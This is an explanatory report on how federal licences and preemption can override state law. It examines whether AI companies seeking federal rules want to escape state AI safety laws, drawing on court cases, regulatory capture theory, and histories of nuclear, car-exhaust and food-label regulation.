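# AI Companies and Federal Licensing as a Shield Against State Regulation

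## How a federal licence can override state law

Most businesses in the United States must follow both federal and state law. When the two conflict, federal law prevails, which lawyers call preemption. A federal licence can therefore sometimes allow a firm to do what a state forbids, or not do what a state requires. Companies in several industries have asked the federal government to license, charter or register them partly for this reason, though it takes evidence to establish how much it mattered compared with their other reasons. The same question now arises for AI companies, which have asked for federal rules since 2023 while California, New York and Illinois passed their own safety laws.

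The simplest example is a steamboat dispute from two centuries ago. New York had granted Robert Livingston and Robert Fulton a monopoly on steamboats in its waters, and they issued permits and seized boats that ran without one, according to the National Archives' *Gibbons v. Ogden (1824)*. Aaron Ogden held rights under the monopoly for the crossing between New York City and Elizabethtown, New Jersey. Thomas Gibbons ran two steamboats on the same route without such rights, and the New York courts ordered him to stop. His defence was that he held a federal licence under a 1793 Act of Congress on the coasting trade. He had acquired the licence in 1818, according to Annenberg Classroom.

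In the Supreme Court case *Gibbons v. Ogden*, Chief Justice John Marshall sided with Gibbons. Ogden's lawyers had argued that the licence only marked a boat as American. Marshall answered that enrolment, a separate registration step, already did that, so the licence had to be a real permission to trade. Federal law contained almost nothing about steam engines. Marshall reasoned that because Congress had not distinguished sail from steam, New York could not exclude a licensed boat for running on steam.

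The ruling in Gibbons v. Ogden was narrower than its reputation. Marshall saw "great force" in the argument that only Congress may regulate trade between states, but he rested the decision on the conflict between New York's law and a right under an Act of Congress. The decree voided the state's laws only so far as they kept out federally licensed boats, and Marshall left quarantine, health and inspection laws to the states. Because the ruling overrode a private monopoly rather than a safety rule, it does not show what happens to the public's protection when a federal licence prevails.

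### Express, field and conflict preemption

Marshall relied on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer by lawyers at the Congressional Research Service, explains how courts apply the clause today. Congress can displace state law explicitly (express preemption), or courts can infer the displacement from what Congress did (field or conflict preemption).

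The Federal Meat Inspection Act expressly bars states from imposing requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court struck down a set of California slaughterhouse rules under that clause, even though a slaughterhouse could have followed both sets of rules.

Conflict preemption needs no such clause. In the Court's standard hypothetical, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbids the sale of those with less than 8%. Nobody could legally sell an avocado in that state, so federal law overrides the state's. Courts also find a conflict where a company could obey both laws but the state's would obstruct what Congress wanted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints because they wanted a mix on the road, and the Court blocked a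 lawsuit that faulted Honda for leaving out a driver's airbag. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects this second kind of conflict as guesswork about purposes that Congress never enacted. Justice Neil Gorsuch joined him in 2020, but as of 2023 theirs was a minority view.

Under field preemption, Congress takes over a whole subject, and even state rules that agree with the federal ones are displaced. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator Corp* (1947), which, like *Gibbons*, depended on a licence. Grain warehouses could choose to take out a federal licence, but under the original Act of 1916 those that did still had to obey state law. Bankers disliked this because anyone lending against a warehouse receipt had to keep up with the laws of 48 states. In 1931 Congress made federal authority over licence-holders "exclusive".

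A grain dealer named Rice later complained to Illinois regulators about several federally licensed warehouses, alleging excessive rates, unsafe elevators and favouritism. The Court held that the state could not regulate nine of the matters in his complaint. Illinois was stricter than the federal government on some of them. For example, it wanted to stop public warehouses from dealing in their own grain, while the federal Act mainly required them to disclose that conflict of interest. The federal scheme prevailed even where it was "a more modest, less pervasive regulatory plan" than the state's. Illinois kept authority only over matters the Act had not touched, such as approval of the warehouses' securities. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, arguing that the majority was uprooting a large body of state law that did not conflict with federal licensing.

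An optional federal licence thus freed its holder from state rules, even though the federal rules were lighter in places. Congress justified the 1931 change by citing the value of warehouse receipts as collateral. That is a legitimate commercial reason to want one set of rules, so the change doesn't show that the warehouses wanted lighter ones.

Under *Rice*, courts should also presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". Adkins and colleagues found that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. After a 2016 decision, several federal appeals courts stopped using it to interpret express clauses, so Congress's exact wording matters more.

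### Floors, ceilings, savings clauses and sunsets

A statute's wording matters most in deciding whether a federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets a minimum and lets states require more. The federal law on electronic fund transfers is a floor because a state law that gives consumers greater protection does not count as inconsistent with it. A ceiling forbids states to require more, as the meat inspection clause does.

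Federal law can bar states from adding requirements whether federal regulation is extensive or light. The clause that does so for medical devices is broad, but Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that it belongs to one of the most intricate regulatory systems in the country. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, by contrast, it cut back federal control of fares and routes and barred states from regulating them, on the theory that competition would serve passengers better than federal or state control.

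A savings clause limits how much state law a federal statute displaces, and its effect will "depend greatly on the specific words used" (Duke University, 2022). Some clauses preserve whole categories of state law. Others leave a company open to liability under state law even if it obeys the federal rule, or preserve existing legal remedies. A savings clause can protect less state law than it seems to. The car safety statute in *Geier* had a clause stating that compliance with federal standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Court held that this clause saved the airbag suit from the statute's express preemption clause, but still blocked the suit as an obstacle to federal policy.

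A sunset is a date on which a provision lapses unless Congress renews it. Its effect depends on which provisions expire. If the preemption lapses, the states get their power back, but if the federal duties lapse and the preemption stays, companies are left with neither set of rules. In May 2025 the House passed a time-limited preemption, a ten-year freeze on most state AI laws. Bullock recounts that its backers cut the term to five years before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it.

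### Licences, charters and looser arrangements

Here, "federal status" means any licence, charter, registration or certification that a federal body grants to a firm or product. Companies and politicians often use these words loosely, and some arrangements that sound official involve no grant at all. The arrangements differ in who can refuse them, what duties come with them, and whether they displace state law.

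| Form | Who can refuse it? | What duties come with it? | Does it displace state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence (permission for an activity) | The agency, in advance; it can usually revoke the licence too | The conditions of the licence | Only as far as the statute provides |
| Charter (the legal creation of a firm, with set powers) | The agency, in advance | Continuing supervision of the firm as a whole | Often, where state law interferes with the firm's federal powers |
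| Registration (entry on an official list) | Often nobody, if the filing is complete | Disclosure, plus any rules for registered firms | Seldom by itself |
| Self-certification (the company's own declaration that it meets a standard) | Nobody in advance; the agency can challenge it later | Meeting the standard and keeping proof | Only if the statute gives the standard that effect |
| Voluntary agreement | Either side | Whatever the parties promised | Ordinarily no |

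Readers can't infer the last column from the name of the federal approval. Rice's complaint had also named the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange with federal status as a "contract market". The Supreme Court held in *Rice v. Board of Trade* (1947), decided the same day as the warehouse case, that this status left the states free to regulate futures trading except where their rules conflicted with federal ones. The outcomes differed because Congress had written "exclusive" into the warehouse statute and had not occupied the field with the futures statute.

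Federal pesticide registration involves a real review, despite its name. Under the statute, states may not add to the federal label, but they may restrict the pesticide's sale and use.

### Two limits on Washington

Congress cannot order states not to legislate. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A 1992 federal law had made it unlawful for most states to authorise sports betting, without making betting a federal crime. New Jersey repealed part of its ban in 2014, and the sports leagues sued. The Court ruled for the state, holding that a valid preemption provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and must be best read as regulating private actors. The betting law failed the second requirement because it restricted only state legislatures and gave betting companies no federal rights or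 obligations.

How much this limit restrains Congress is debatable. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) read *Murphy* to mean that Congress may not bar states from regulating a field unless it also creates a federal scheme for private conduct in that field. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, similarly argues that the 2025 freeze on state AI laws "seemed to strain" the constitutional bounds of preemption, since it would have barred state rules whether or not they conflicted with federal law.

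The airline statute counts against the stronger version of this argument. Its text is addressed to the states ("no State ... shall enact or enforce any law"), and the federal rules on the same subjects had shrunk. The Court in *Murphy* still approved it because it gave airlines a federal right to do business subject only to certain federal constraints. Congress could perhaps do the same for another industry, with little federal regulation, if it carefully drafted the law as a right for companies rather than as an order to legislatures, like the betting law. So far, the political limits on Congress have been firmer than the legal ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress has displaced state law on a new technology, it has typically replaced it with a substantive federal rule.

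The other limit is on the executive branch, whose regulations can displace state law as statutes do, but only with authority from Congress. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency without such authority "literally has no power to act, let alone preempt" a state's law. An agency that disclaims authority over a service can lose the power to stop states from regulating it, as later happened with broadband. Executive orders must also rest on a statute or the president's own constitutional powers. Justice Thomas has gone further and doubted that a mere agency policy can displace state law at all. Informal federal approval of a product, with no statute behind it, therefore gives a company little protection against state law, though it may be useful in other ways.

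### What a state can lose

Preemption is rarely all or nothing, and a state can lose the power to write rules but keep the power to enforce them. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that when Congress took over nutrition labelling, it let states enforce the federal rules but not change them. Courts have sometimes reached a similar result by interpretation. Two federal statutes bar state requirements "in addition to, or different" from federal ones, but the Supreme Court has read both to allow identical state requirements and to let a state provide its own damages remedy for a breach.

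Injury lawsuits are the third thing at stake, and often the most fiercely contested. When a jury finds a product negligently designed, the maker must change the design or expect to pay again, so a verdict can work like a regulation. In its brief in *Geier*, the US Chamber of Commerce called common-law decision-making "notoriously ill-suited" to setting national standards that balance many interests. The legal scholar Thomas McGarity has answered that agencies can't foresee every way a business may cause harm, and that lawsuits fill the gaps. Both points seem partly right, and Congress has not settled on one answer.

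Whether federal law overrides state law can depend on a single word in the statute. A clause barring state "requirements" normally blocks injury suits, as makers of medical devices have successfully argued. The Court held that a boat safety clause barring "a law or regulation" did not block them, partly because a savings clause supported that reading. For prescription drugs, the result depends on the type of manufacturer. An injured patient can sue a brand-name manufacturer over a weak warning label because the company can strengthen it without asking the federal regulator first. The same suit fails against a generic manufacturer, which must copy the brand-name label.

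Lawsuits under state law can survive even where states have lost most of their power to regulate. States may not regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages under state law for the plutonium contamination of a worker at a nuclear laboratory. Congress had provided no federal remedy for such injuries, and the Court found it "difficult to believe" that Congress had meant to leave victims with no recourse in court without saying so.

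## Why a company would ask to be regulated, and how to tell its motive

Companies usually oppose new rules, so a request for federal regulation needs explanation. Stigler (1971) gave the best-known one in *The theory of economic regulation*, arguing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He said an industry can seek four things from government: cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fixed prices. Firms often prefer entry control to cash because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal body that then licensed airlines, had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

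Stigler overstated his case. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that businesses often fight costly rules and lose. His statistics were also ambiguous. He found that in the early 1930s states allowed heavier trucks where the average railway haul was longer, and inferred that railways had pushed for tight limits where trucks competed with them. But long hauls may just reflect a thinly populated state, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people.

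The economist Sam Peltzman, who put Stigler's theory into mathematical form, defends a milder version of it. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule may do good on balance and still favour large firms. For example, established drug companies can afford to prove a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can.

A company may also support regulation to escape another government's rules, a motive that is not among Stigler's four benefits. *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) named this motive "defensive preemption", which here means industry support for a federal rule mainly because it displaces state rules. The paper built on *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution*, a 1985 article by Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian, which argued that the first significant federal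 air pollution laws came partly from lobbying by the car and soft coal industries. Both industries faced the threat of inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws, and preferred a uniform federal standard that would displace those laws.

State action can also lead environmentalists to ask for a national law, since they may find that a few state laws do not solve their problem. DeShazo and Freeman call this convergence with industry the "regulatory sweet spot". They saw it in climate policy, and expected that federal climate legislation would soon include cap-and-trade, a system of tradable emission permits. Seven years later, Johnston (2014) explained in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that Congress had failed to act because most states relied on coal or gas for power and would have lost out in the short and medium term. Defensive preemption thus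 seems to explain who asks Congress for a law better than it predicts whether Congress will pass it.

Johnston also offers a rival account of the early pollution laws. In his view, industry and labour in older, polluted states, which were already regulating, backed federal minimum standards because the standards held back competitors in cleaner, less developed states. That would give a company a selfish reason to want a federal floor, even if that floor preempted no state law.

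### A worked example

Suppose a firm expects state rules to cost it 40 units, and Congress is considering a fairly strict federal rule that would cost it 25. The firm's position on the federal rule depends on whether the rule is a ceiling or a floor, and on how costly the firm expects state rules to be.

| Situation | Cost of state duties | Cost of federal rule | Total | Firm's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
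| States threaten strict rules, no federal law | 40 | 0 | 40 | Starting point |
| Strict federal ceiling | 0 | 25 | 25 | Supports |
| Same federal rule as a floor | 20 | 25 | 45 | Opposes |
| State threat weakens, no federal law | 10 | 0 | 10 | New starting point |
| Strict federal ceiling | 0 | 25 | 25 | Opposes |
| Lax federal ceiling | 0 | 5 | 5 | Supports |

The firm supports a ceiling whenever the federal rule costs less than the state rules it expects. It supports a floor only if the floor costs less than the state duties it replaces, which is a harder condition to meet. In the example, a floor replaces only 20 of the 40 in expected state costs, so the firm would accept a floor costing up to 20 and a ceiling costing up to 40.

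The threat of state regulation therefore determines how strict a federal rule industry will accept. Industry responds to the expected cost of state rules, so a 50% chance of rules costing 80 has roughly the same effect as certain rules costing 40. A governor's veto or a court ruling against one state can weaken industry's support for a federal bill even if the bill has not changed. Once a federal ceiling takes effect, it removes the threat, and industry no longer has this reason to accept anything stricter later.

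Hills (2007) argues in *Against Preemption* that state laws that burden business can benefit the public. Congress tends to avoid controversial subjects, and these laws give business a reason to put those subjects on its agenda. He would have courts read federal statutes against preemption, so that companies wanting preemption must ask Congress for it. Their opponents tend to rely on publicity, which makes the debate more visible.

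The example leaves out where the firm's saving of 15 comes from. It could come from weaker protection for the public. But if several states require the same safety test in different formats, a single federal format could save the firm 15 without making anyone less safe.

### The case for a single national rule

That second possibility is central to the public-interest case for preemption. Untereiner (2007), testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that uniform rules cut the cost of doing business and make it easier for small firms to enter a market. He added that they leave technical decisions to expert regulators with a national view rather than to city officials, elected state judges and lay juries. The Chamber represents business, but the argument is sound where a federal rule replaces many others. Where it replaces few or none, Peltzman's point about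 the burden on small firms applies.

Uniformity also has a drawback, which Johnston illustrates with three states that each have a polluted lake. A clean-up costs $100 in each state, and is worth $20 to the first, $110 to the second and $150 to the third. If each state decides for itself, only the second and third clean up. If a national majority requires all three to clean up, the first state must spend $100 for a benefit of $20. The case for a uniform rule is stronger when one state's decisions harm people elsewhere, or when an industry has large economies of scale. Fu and Phillips-Robins say the development of general AI models has such economies of scale. The models are fairly similar across the country, cost a great deal to create and cost little to supply to one more customer.

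State rules do not always protect the public, either. Stigler reports that Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they competed with trains by serving two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A federal law overriding the 7,000-pound limit would have removed a favour to the railways.

For AI, the usual argument is that the states are creating a "patchwork". Thierer (2025) made this argument to a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, on behalf of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He said that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending nationwide, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. The bills defined "high risk", "consequential decision" and sometimes even "artificial intelligence" differently. State officials also lack the technical expertise and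 classified intelligence available in Washington. The worry extends beyond industry and its allies. Thierer quoted the Democratic governors of Colorado, Connecticut and New York, who had all complained about differing state rules.

Critics reply that most bills never become law. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy that found 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Most were narrow. For example, 22 states acted against AI-generated sexual imagery of children or of people who had not consented, and 16 set up bodies to study AI. Only Colorado had passed a broad law with significant duties for developers. This tally predates the state frontier laws, so it understates what AI labs now face. Still, Fu and Phillips-Robins noted at the time that the frontier bills then pending would impose largely similar transparency duties. Complying with similar laws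 in several states can mean duplicated work, but that is a smaller burden than contradictory duties.

Defenders of state authority also value policy experiments. The campaign group PIRG argues in *Tying the Hands of States* that a state can quickly correct a failed policy, and that the failure does not affect residents of the other 49. Thierer answers that an experiment affects more than one state if companies everywhere follow the strictest large state's rule.

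He may be right, but his answer weakens the patchwork argument. If every company follows California's rule nationwide, there is already one national rule in practice, and the complaint is about who wrote it and how strict it is. Both complaints can be valid for different laws, though neither is a reason for a lax national rule. They also need different evidence. A company that complains of a patchwork should be able to name duties that conflict or multiply its work, and one that complains that a single state governs the rest should be able to explain why it can't limit its compliance to that state.

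### When Congress has preempted

Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress had handled earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food. They found that preemption had three main purposes: preventing conflicting laws from splitting a national industry, restraining a single outlier state, and using federal expertise, especially on national security. These closely match the public-interest arguments. However, Fu and Phillips-Robins attribute these purposes to Congress, and the companies that lobbied for the same laws may have had others.

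Differences between state laws have not usually been enough for Congress to preempt them. The industry also had to form a truly national market, in which economies of scale outweighed the benefits of local choice. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that federal action against an outlier state makes sense only if the state's rule is flawed in substance and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard.

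Congress has been most likely to act after conflicting state laws begin to multiply but before they become entrenched. Supporters of regulation can then make a deal with an industry "more afraid of multiplying state requirements than any single federal rule". Car makers and food companies both turned to Congress at about that stage, which is close to DeShazo and Freeman's sweet spot. The same history therefore fits both explanations, because conflicting state laws gave Congress a good reason to act and industry's fear of them helped supply the political support.

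Congress has rarely taken over a whole policy area from the states, and it has often adjusted the division of power later. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Preemption Choice* likewise describes overlapping federal and state authority as the norm, but describes the use of preemption as more aggressive in recent years.

A company that asks for a single federal regulator may be accepting a real burden, and may come to regret it. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that one regulator can become a bottleneck, a criticism others have made of the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Stigler cites an older estimate that the cost and delay of federal reviews made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6 percent more expensive than gas sold within a state.

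### Five tests of motive

Companies would ask for federal rules under either explanation, so the request alone is weak evidence of motive. Five tests, based on what companies do and what terms they accept, can narrow the possibilities.

The timing of a company's request for federal rules can help show its motive. If no state was threatening to regulate when the company asked, it probably wasn't trying to block state laws, though it may have seen them coming. A request made just after a state passed a law is limited evidence of that motive, because a company sincerely worried about conflicting rules would also wait until there were some. The evidence is stronger if the company had opposed federal rules until states began to regulate.

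One way to test a company's motive is to ask whether it would still support the federal rule as a floor that states could exceed. The firm in the example supports the ceiling at 25 and opposes the floor at 45, which shows that its support depended on preemption. This doesn't show why it wanted preemption, because a floor allows both stricter state rules and differences between states. If the company would accept a ceiling as strict as the strictest state law, it probably wants uniformity. Supporting a floor doesn't prove public spirit either, since Johnston describes firms that wanted to burden their competitors. Congress seldom offers the same rule in both forms, so the evidence often consists of lobbying positions on amendments.

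The addition test is whether the federal rule requires more than the company already does. If it doesn't, the company gives up almost nothing in return for preemption. But a law that copies current practice can still be worth passing, because it binds less careful competitors and stops the company from quietly abandoning the practice. A rule that does add duties may appeal to a large company for the reason Peltzman gives, that smaller rivals will find those duties harder to meet.

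The exit test applies when federal status does not shield a company from state law, or no longer does. A company that then drops the status, or resists taking it on, probably valued the shield. One that keeps it may have wanted other benefits, such as credibility with customers or access to a market. But a company may also leave because federal supervision costs money or because its business has changed, and it may stay because leaving is expensive.

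The sequence test is whether preemption begins before an agency has written the federal rules and can enforce them. If state law lapses at once and the federal rules take two years, the firm in the example pays nothing for those two years. It also has less reason to help the agency finish, because the threat of state regulation is gone. But Congress sets these dates, and a gap may result from haste or compromise. A short gap can also spare companies from building separate state and federal compliance systems. The gap is better evidence of motive if the company asked for it, or opposed a clause keeping state law in force until the federal rules were ready.

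Mixed motives are normal. A company can believe that its product needs federal oversight, dislike filing similar reports in several states, and also welcome a rule weaker than California's. Carrigan and Coglianese fault Stigler for assuming that private and public interests conflict, when one regulation can serve both. The tests can therefore show how far a company's support depends on preemption, but not what its executives believe. The motive also doesn't determine whether the law is good. If only three states had rules, a firm might back a strict federal ceiling purely to escape them, and the ceiling would still give people in the other 47 states protection they had lacked.

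## Nuclear plants, car exhaust and food labels, 1965 to 2016

The federal rules that displaced state ones have sometimes been strict and sometimes weak. Four cases between 1965 and 2016 include both kinds: radioactive releases from nuclear plants, car exhaust, nutrition labels, and labels for genetically modified food. In the nuclear case, as in *Gibbons v. Ogden*, a company with a federal licence defeated a state rule, but this time the rule was a safety limit.

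### Minnesota's limits for the Monticello reactor

In June 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, allowed Northern States Power to build a reactor at Monticello, on the Mississippi about 35 miles north-west of Minneapolis. The utility also applied to a new state body, the Minnesota Pollution Control Agency, for a permit to discharge radioactive waste. Opponents feared the waste would harm people in Minneapolis and St Paul, which took drinking water from the river downstream. The state agency could not settle the dispute on its own, so it hired Ernest Tsivoglou, a former US Public Health Service official.

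Tsivoglou thought people tended to exaggerate the danger of radiation compared with other pollutants, but he still wanted releases kept to a minimum. His recommendations would have cut permitted doses to about 2 or 3 percent of the federal limits, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor agency. The AEC allowed a person at the plant's boundary a dose of 500 millirem a year, so Minnesota's limits worked out at roughly 10 to 15 millirem. For comparison, natural sources supply more than 100 millirem a year.

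The gap was similar for gases leaving the plant's stack. A draft permit that the state sent to the Atomic Energy Commission (1969) allowed an average of 0.01 curies per second over a year and 0.05 over any seven days. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) Under the federal rules, Northern States had proposed a limit of 0.48 curies per second, which AEC staff were still reviewing in January 1970. The state's annual limit was about one forty-eighth of that and close to what the utility expected the stack to emit in normal operation, so it left little margin for a bad year. The utility also worried that liquid waste could force the plant to shut down, because the concentration of radioactivity could exceed the state's limit when the river was low.

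The AEC warned Minnesota on 8 May 1969 that states had no authority over radiation from nuclear plants. The executive director of the state agency replied that it had approved the permit on 12 May (Badalich, 1969).

Northern States sued in August, but the AEC wanted a ruling more than the utility did. The plant was nearly finished, and the utility tried to settle so that the plant could open. AEC commissioner James Ramey objected that a settlement would leave the legal question open and weaken the AEC's position with other states. The AEC also told the White House that if Minnesota went unopposed, other states would follow and the nuclear power programme would stop or shrink. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, thought a state should have the right to set stricter limits, and the Justice Department stayed out of the case.

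In February 1970 the utility agreed to comply with Minnesota's limits but kept suing. It had argued that the limits were virtually impossible to meet in the near future and would cost far too much, according to *Federal and State Responsibilities in the Environmental Control of Nuclear Power Plants*, a law review note from about 1972. The promise to comply suggests that the utility had overstated the difficulty, or that opening the plant late would have cost it even more.

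### The court's decision

A federal district court ruled for the utility in December 1970, and an appeals court upheld the decision two to one in 1971. Writing for the majority in *Northern States Power Company v. the State of Minnesota*, Chief Judge Matthes (1971) accepted that the utility could obey both sets of limits and that no provision of the Atomic Energy Act expressly gave the AEC sole authority over radiation from nuclear plants. He nevertheless concluded that Congress had reserved the whole field of regulation for the federal government.

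Matthes's main evidence was a 1959 amendment that let the AEC hand control of some less dangerous radioactive materials to states by agreement, but forbade it to hand over control of reactors. He reasoned that such agreements would have been pointless if states already had power over radiation. The congressional committee behind the amendment had also written that it did not intend "to leave any room for the exercise of dual or concurrent jurisdiction". Congress had told the AEC to balance safety against industrial progress, and Matthes argued that states free to set stricter limits might be so "overprotective" that they held back nuclear power.

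Judge Van Oosterhout dissented. He would have let a state health law stand unless Congress had unmistakably displaced it, and he pointed out that Congress knew how to write an express preemption clause and hadn't written one. At the 1959 hearings, the committee's counsel asked whether the bill should settle the status of reactor rules that Minnesota had already drafted. The AEC's lawyer preferred to leave the exact extent of preemption to the courts.

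The Supreme Court affirmed the decision on 3 April 1972 without giving reasons. No court had decided whether the federal limits were safe enough, because the two sides had agreed to leave that question out of the case.

Minnesota tried to keep some influence over the plant by other means. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Initial Decision Authorizing the Provisional Licensing of Full Power Operation* (1971), the state asked that the federal operating licence either require compliance with the state's permit or be withheld until the courts had ruled on the state's powers. The AEC's licensing board authorised full-power operation in January 1971, before the appeal. In October the state asked the utility for continuous data from monitors in the plant's stack, vents and drains, according to *Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant Radioactive Effluent Releases*.

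### How the federal limits tightened

The AEC and its successor kept the basic limit of 500 millirem but added much lower targets for the design of new plants.

| Rule | Dose to a person near the plant | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AEC, in force in 1969 | 500 millirem a year | Legal limit |
| Minnesota permit, May 1969 | Roughly 10 to 15 millirem a year | Legal limit |
| AEC, December 1970 | "As low as practicable" | Duty without a number |
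| AEC proposal, June 1971 | 5 millirem a year from liquids and 5 from gases, for a whole site | Design target |
| Final federal rule | 3 millirem a year from liquids and 5 from gases, for each reactor | Design target |

The final targets were about as low as Minnesota's limits, though less binding. How much of this change Minnesota caused is less clear. AEC staff had started work on the change before the state set any limits. In July 1968 Forrest Western, who ran the AEC's radiation standards division, proposed modest changes because sources of radiation were multiplying and federal advice had moved ahead of the AEC's rules. In March 1969, a few weeks after Tsivoglou's report, Western proposed cutting radioactivity in waste water to 1 percent of the existing limit. This and a proposed cut for gases together went further than Tsivoglou had recommended for Monticello. Walker, who had full access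 to the agency's records, attributes the tougher drafts to the challenge from Minnesota, although the staff's stated reasons had not changed.

The commissioners rejected numerical cuts in October 1969, but in February 1970, with one dissent, they approved targets of 1 to 2 percent of the existing limits for water and 3 to 6 percent for gases. Then Congressman Chet Holifield, a leading member of the committee that oversaw the AEC, threatened to withdraw his support, and the AEC removed the numbers. Many nuclear companies wanted the numbers back. Of the 80 public comments on the AEC's draft, 25 asked for numerical targets, and 19 of those came from utilities and reactor suppliers. Westinghouse said that a vague duty would lead to disputes and slow licensing.

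When the AEC proposed numbers again in June 1971, Minnesota was no longer the main source of pressure. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, had gained national attention by arguing that the existing limits could cause thousands of deaths from cancer. The new Environmental Protection Agency was also preparing to set limits, and the AEC did not want to lose influence to it. AEC officials denied that they were responding to their critics. Walker doubts the denial because the AEC went ahead despite objections from Holifield and several utility executives.

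Minnesota probably helped cause the stricter drafts of 1969 and the AEC's change of mind in early 1970, but it was only one of several causes of the numbers proposed in 1971. The AEC took all these steps before the appeals court ruled, while the state's power was still in doubt. The threat of state regulation can therefore influence a federal agency as well as an industry.

The agency later relaxed some of the targets. For example, it tripled the target for radioactive iodine to 15 millirem and applied its targets to each reactor instead of each site. The *Opinion of the Commission*, issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after it replaced the AEC, cites hearing evidence that the lower iodine figure was not practicable, so that change may have had a reason other than the end of the threat of state regulation. Minnesota was one of five main participants in those hearings, so it could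 still present its views after it had lost the power to regulate.

The targets probably changed the rules more than the releases, since in 1968 ten of the eleven reactors then operating had released less than 3.4 percent of the federal limit for gases. The new rules did require plants to install control equipment and report their releases twice a year, which made it harder for a careless operator to let releases rise towards the old limit.

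### Car exhaust and the California waiver

Carmakers, unlike Northern States, sought preemption from Congress. California set the country's first limits on car exhaust in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. The industry opposed the limits and, after losing, argued that California was a special case that neither the federal government nor other states needed to copy. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that carmakers called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own.

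In 1965 Congress authorised federal limits on vehicle emissions, and the first limits, for 1968 models, largely followed California's. After a long dispute, Congress overrode state limits in 1967 but let California apply for a waiver to keep setting its own. Carmakers therefore had to design for at most two standards. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry could accept two but no more.

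The waiver preserved some of the pressure that had produced the federal law. In 1977 Congress increased that pressure by letting other states adopt California's limits, provided they copied them exactly. California approved the first limits on greenhouse gases from cars in 2004, and more than a dozen states adopted them. In 2009 the carmakers backed national limits close to California's, and California agreed to accept compliance with the federal rule in place of its own. President Obama wanted national limits anyway, so pressure from California wasn't the only cause. But California had already written a detailed rule, and the carmakers had reason to fear that more states would adopt it.

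The federal government can also take the exception away. In 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled three of California's waivers, including one for a rule that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035.

### Two laws on food labels

In the late 1980s, as many states considered bills on nutrition labels, food manufacturers also lobbied Congress to preempt state rules. The first Bush administration doubted that preemption was necessary, and state leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress addressed the states' concerns by writing firm rules and letting state officials enforce them, and the administration then supported the bill. The law, passed in 1990, kept state rules on nutrition information in force until the corresponding federal regulations took effect.

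In 2014 Vermont passed a law that required labels on genetically modified food, and it took effect in July 2016. Less than a month later, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labelling requirements and replaced them with a standard that Fu and Phillips-Robins call "far weaker". Companies could, for example, disclose the information through a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone. The Department of Agriculture did not publish its regulations until December 2018, and companies did not have to comply until 2022, so for more than five years neither Vermont nor the federal government required a label.

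Only Vermont had such a law in force, but the industry was also worried about other states. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect once enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. The companies also had a reasonable objection to the labels. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no additional risk, and many thought a prominent label would mislead shoppers. People who wanted the information for other reasons still lost it, but there is little sign that the weaker law made anyone less safe.

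### What separated strong rules from weak ones

| Case | Federal rule in force when preemption began? | Could states enforce the federal rule? | Could any state go further? | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor releases | Yes | No | No | Loose in 1969, then tightened |
| Car exhaust, 1967 | Adopted, starting with 1968 models | Little role | Yes, California | Tightened repeatedly |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Yes | Yes | No | Firm |
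| Genetically modified food, 2016 | No | No provision for it | No | Weak |

The cases differ most clearly in whether the federal government had written its rule by the time state law was preempted. When the rule already exists, legislators can see what they are getting in exchange for state protections. In 2016, Congress had no such rule for food labels and left most of the detail to an agency.

State enforcement and California's waiver each left someone outside the federal agency with power to act. State officials could pursue a misleading nutrition label if federal regulators were slow, and California could set a tighter limit and show that carmakers could meet it. Minnesota had neither power over nuclear plants after 1972. Dissenting scientists and a rival agency had also put pressure on the AEC, but no law guaranteed that they would continue to do so.

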